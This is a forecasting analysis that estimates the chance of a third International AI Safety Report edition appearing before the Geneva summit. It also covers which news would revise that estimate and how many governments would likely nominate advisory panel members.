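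The estimated probability of funding is 65%, with a range of 50–75%. The count of British decisions gives 75%, the price is low, and the government has promised to provide the secretariat until the report has a permanent home. However, no third edition appears to have been publicly commissioned, and the UN panel now offers governments what Xinhua calls a "shared evidence base", which is close to what governments at Bletchley wanted from Bengio. The lack of a published contract is only weak evidence against funding. The first contract with Mila dates from three months after the interim report came out, so work may already be under way.

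The estimated chance of finding a chair is 90%, with a range of 85–95%. Bengio has led every edition, but he now also co-chairs the UN panel, whose next annual report is due in May 2027. He could decline, or the two roles could prove incompatible. A government willing to pay could probably find a successor, perhaps one of the lead writers.

The estimated chance that a full report comes out before the Geneva summit is 80%, with a range of 70–85%. All three long reports came out before their summits, and Geneva falls 16 months after New Delhi, so a team on the usual yearly schedule would have time to spare. The main danger is a late start. Bengio and colleagues spent about five months planning the second edition before most of the writing. A team that started in December 2026 would have only about as long as Bengio needed for the interim report. It might publish something shorter and call it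 an update, which would not count.

Multiplying the middle estimates gives 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 47%. The low ends give 30% and the high ends 61%, but the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a range of 35–60% seems reasonable. The 47% estimate is far below the 86% from counting publications, mostly because of the doubt about funding. If someone had already signed a contract for the third edition, the same calculation would give 72%.

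### News that would move the forecast

The first place to check is the report's own website, where the British government says future editions will appear. In November 2025, ten weeks before the last full edition came out, the International AI Safety Report team announced it for early 2026 in the press release for the second Key Update. If the team left the same interval before Geneva, it would announce the next edition by 12 April 2027.

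| News | Revised chance |
|---|---|
| An official announcement of a third edition due before the summit | 85–90% |
| A new contract for writers, with no publication date | About 70% |
| A new Key Update, with no word on a full edition | 50–55% |
| Bengio steps down and nobody succeeds him | About 20% |
| No announcement by 12 April 2027 | About 10% |
| A decision to merge the series into the UN panel's work | Below 5% |

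These figures have to be consistent with the original 47%, and they are if the chance of an announcement by 12 April is 48%, since 0.48 × 88% plus 0.52 × 10% is about 47%. A forecaster who thinks an announcement is much more likely than that should raise the estimate today instead of waiting for the news.

The Swiss plans matter less than a British decision, because the team has never needed a host's help to finish writing the report. A place on the Geneva programme would still be encouraging and might persuade a hesitant government to pay.

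### How many governments will be on the list

A second question is how many governments the third edition will name, if it appears. The count should include countries that the published edition lists as having nominated a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, or of whatever body replaces it, and exclude international organisations. PR Newswire said the 2026 panel had nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", while Bengio and colleagues counted 29 nations plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. Both are correct, but a question about "more than 30" would resolve differently depending on which count the forecaster used.

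The best guess is that 29 countries will hold seats, with an 80% chance that the number falls between 25 and 31. A country keeps its seat unless it acts to leave, and only the United States is known to have done so since 2024. The number has never risen above 30, so a large increase is unlikely. The range extends further below 29 than above it because governments that now follow the UN panel may not bother to replace a nominee who leaves.

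The remaining 20% is mostly the chance that the format changes. A new host could invite many more countries, or follow the UN in appointing experts who serve in a personal capacity. The number could then fall to zero even if no government had turned against the report.
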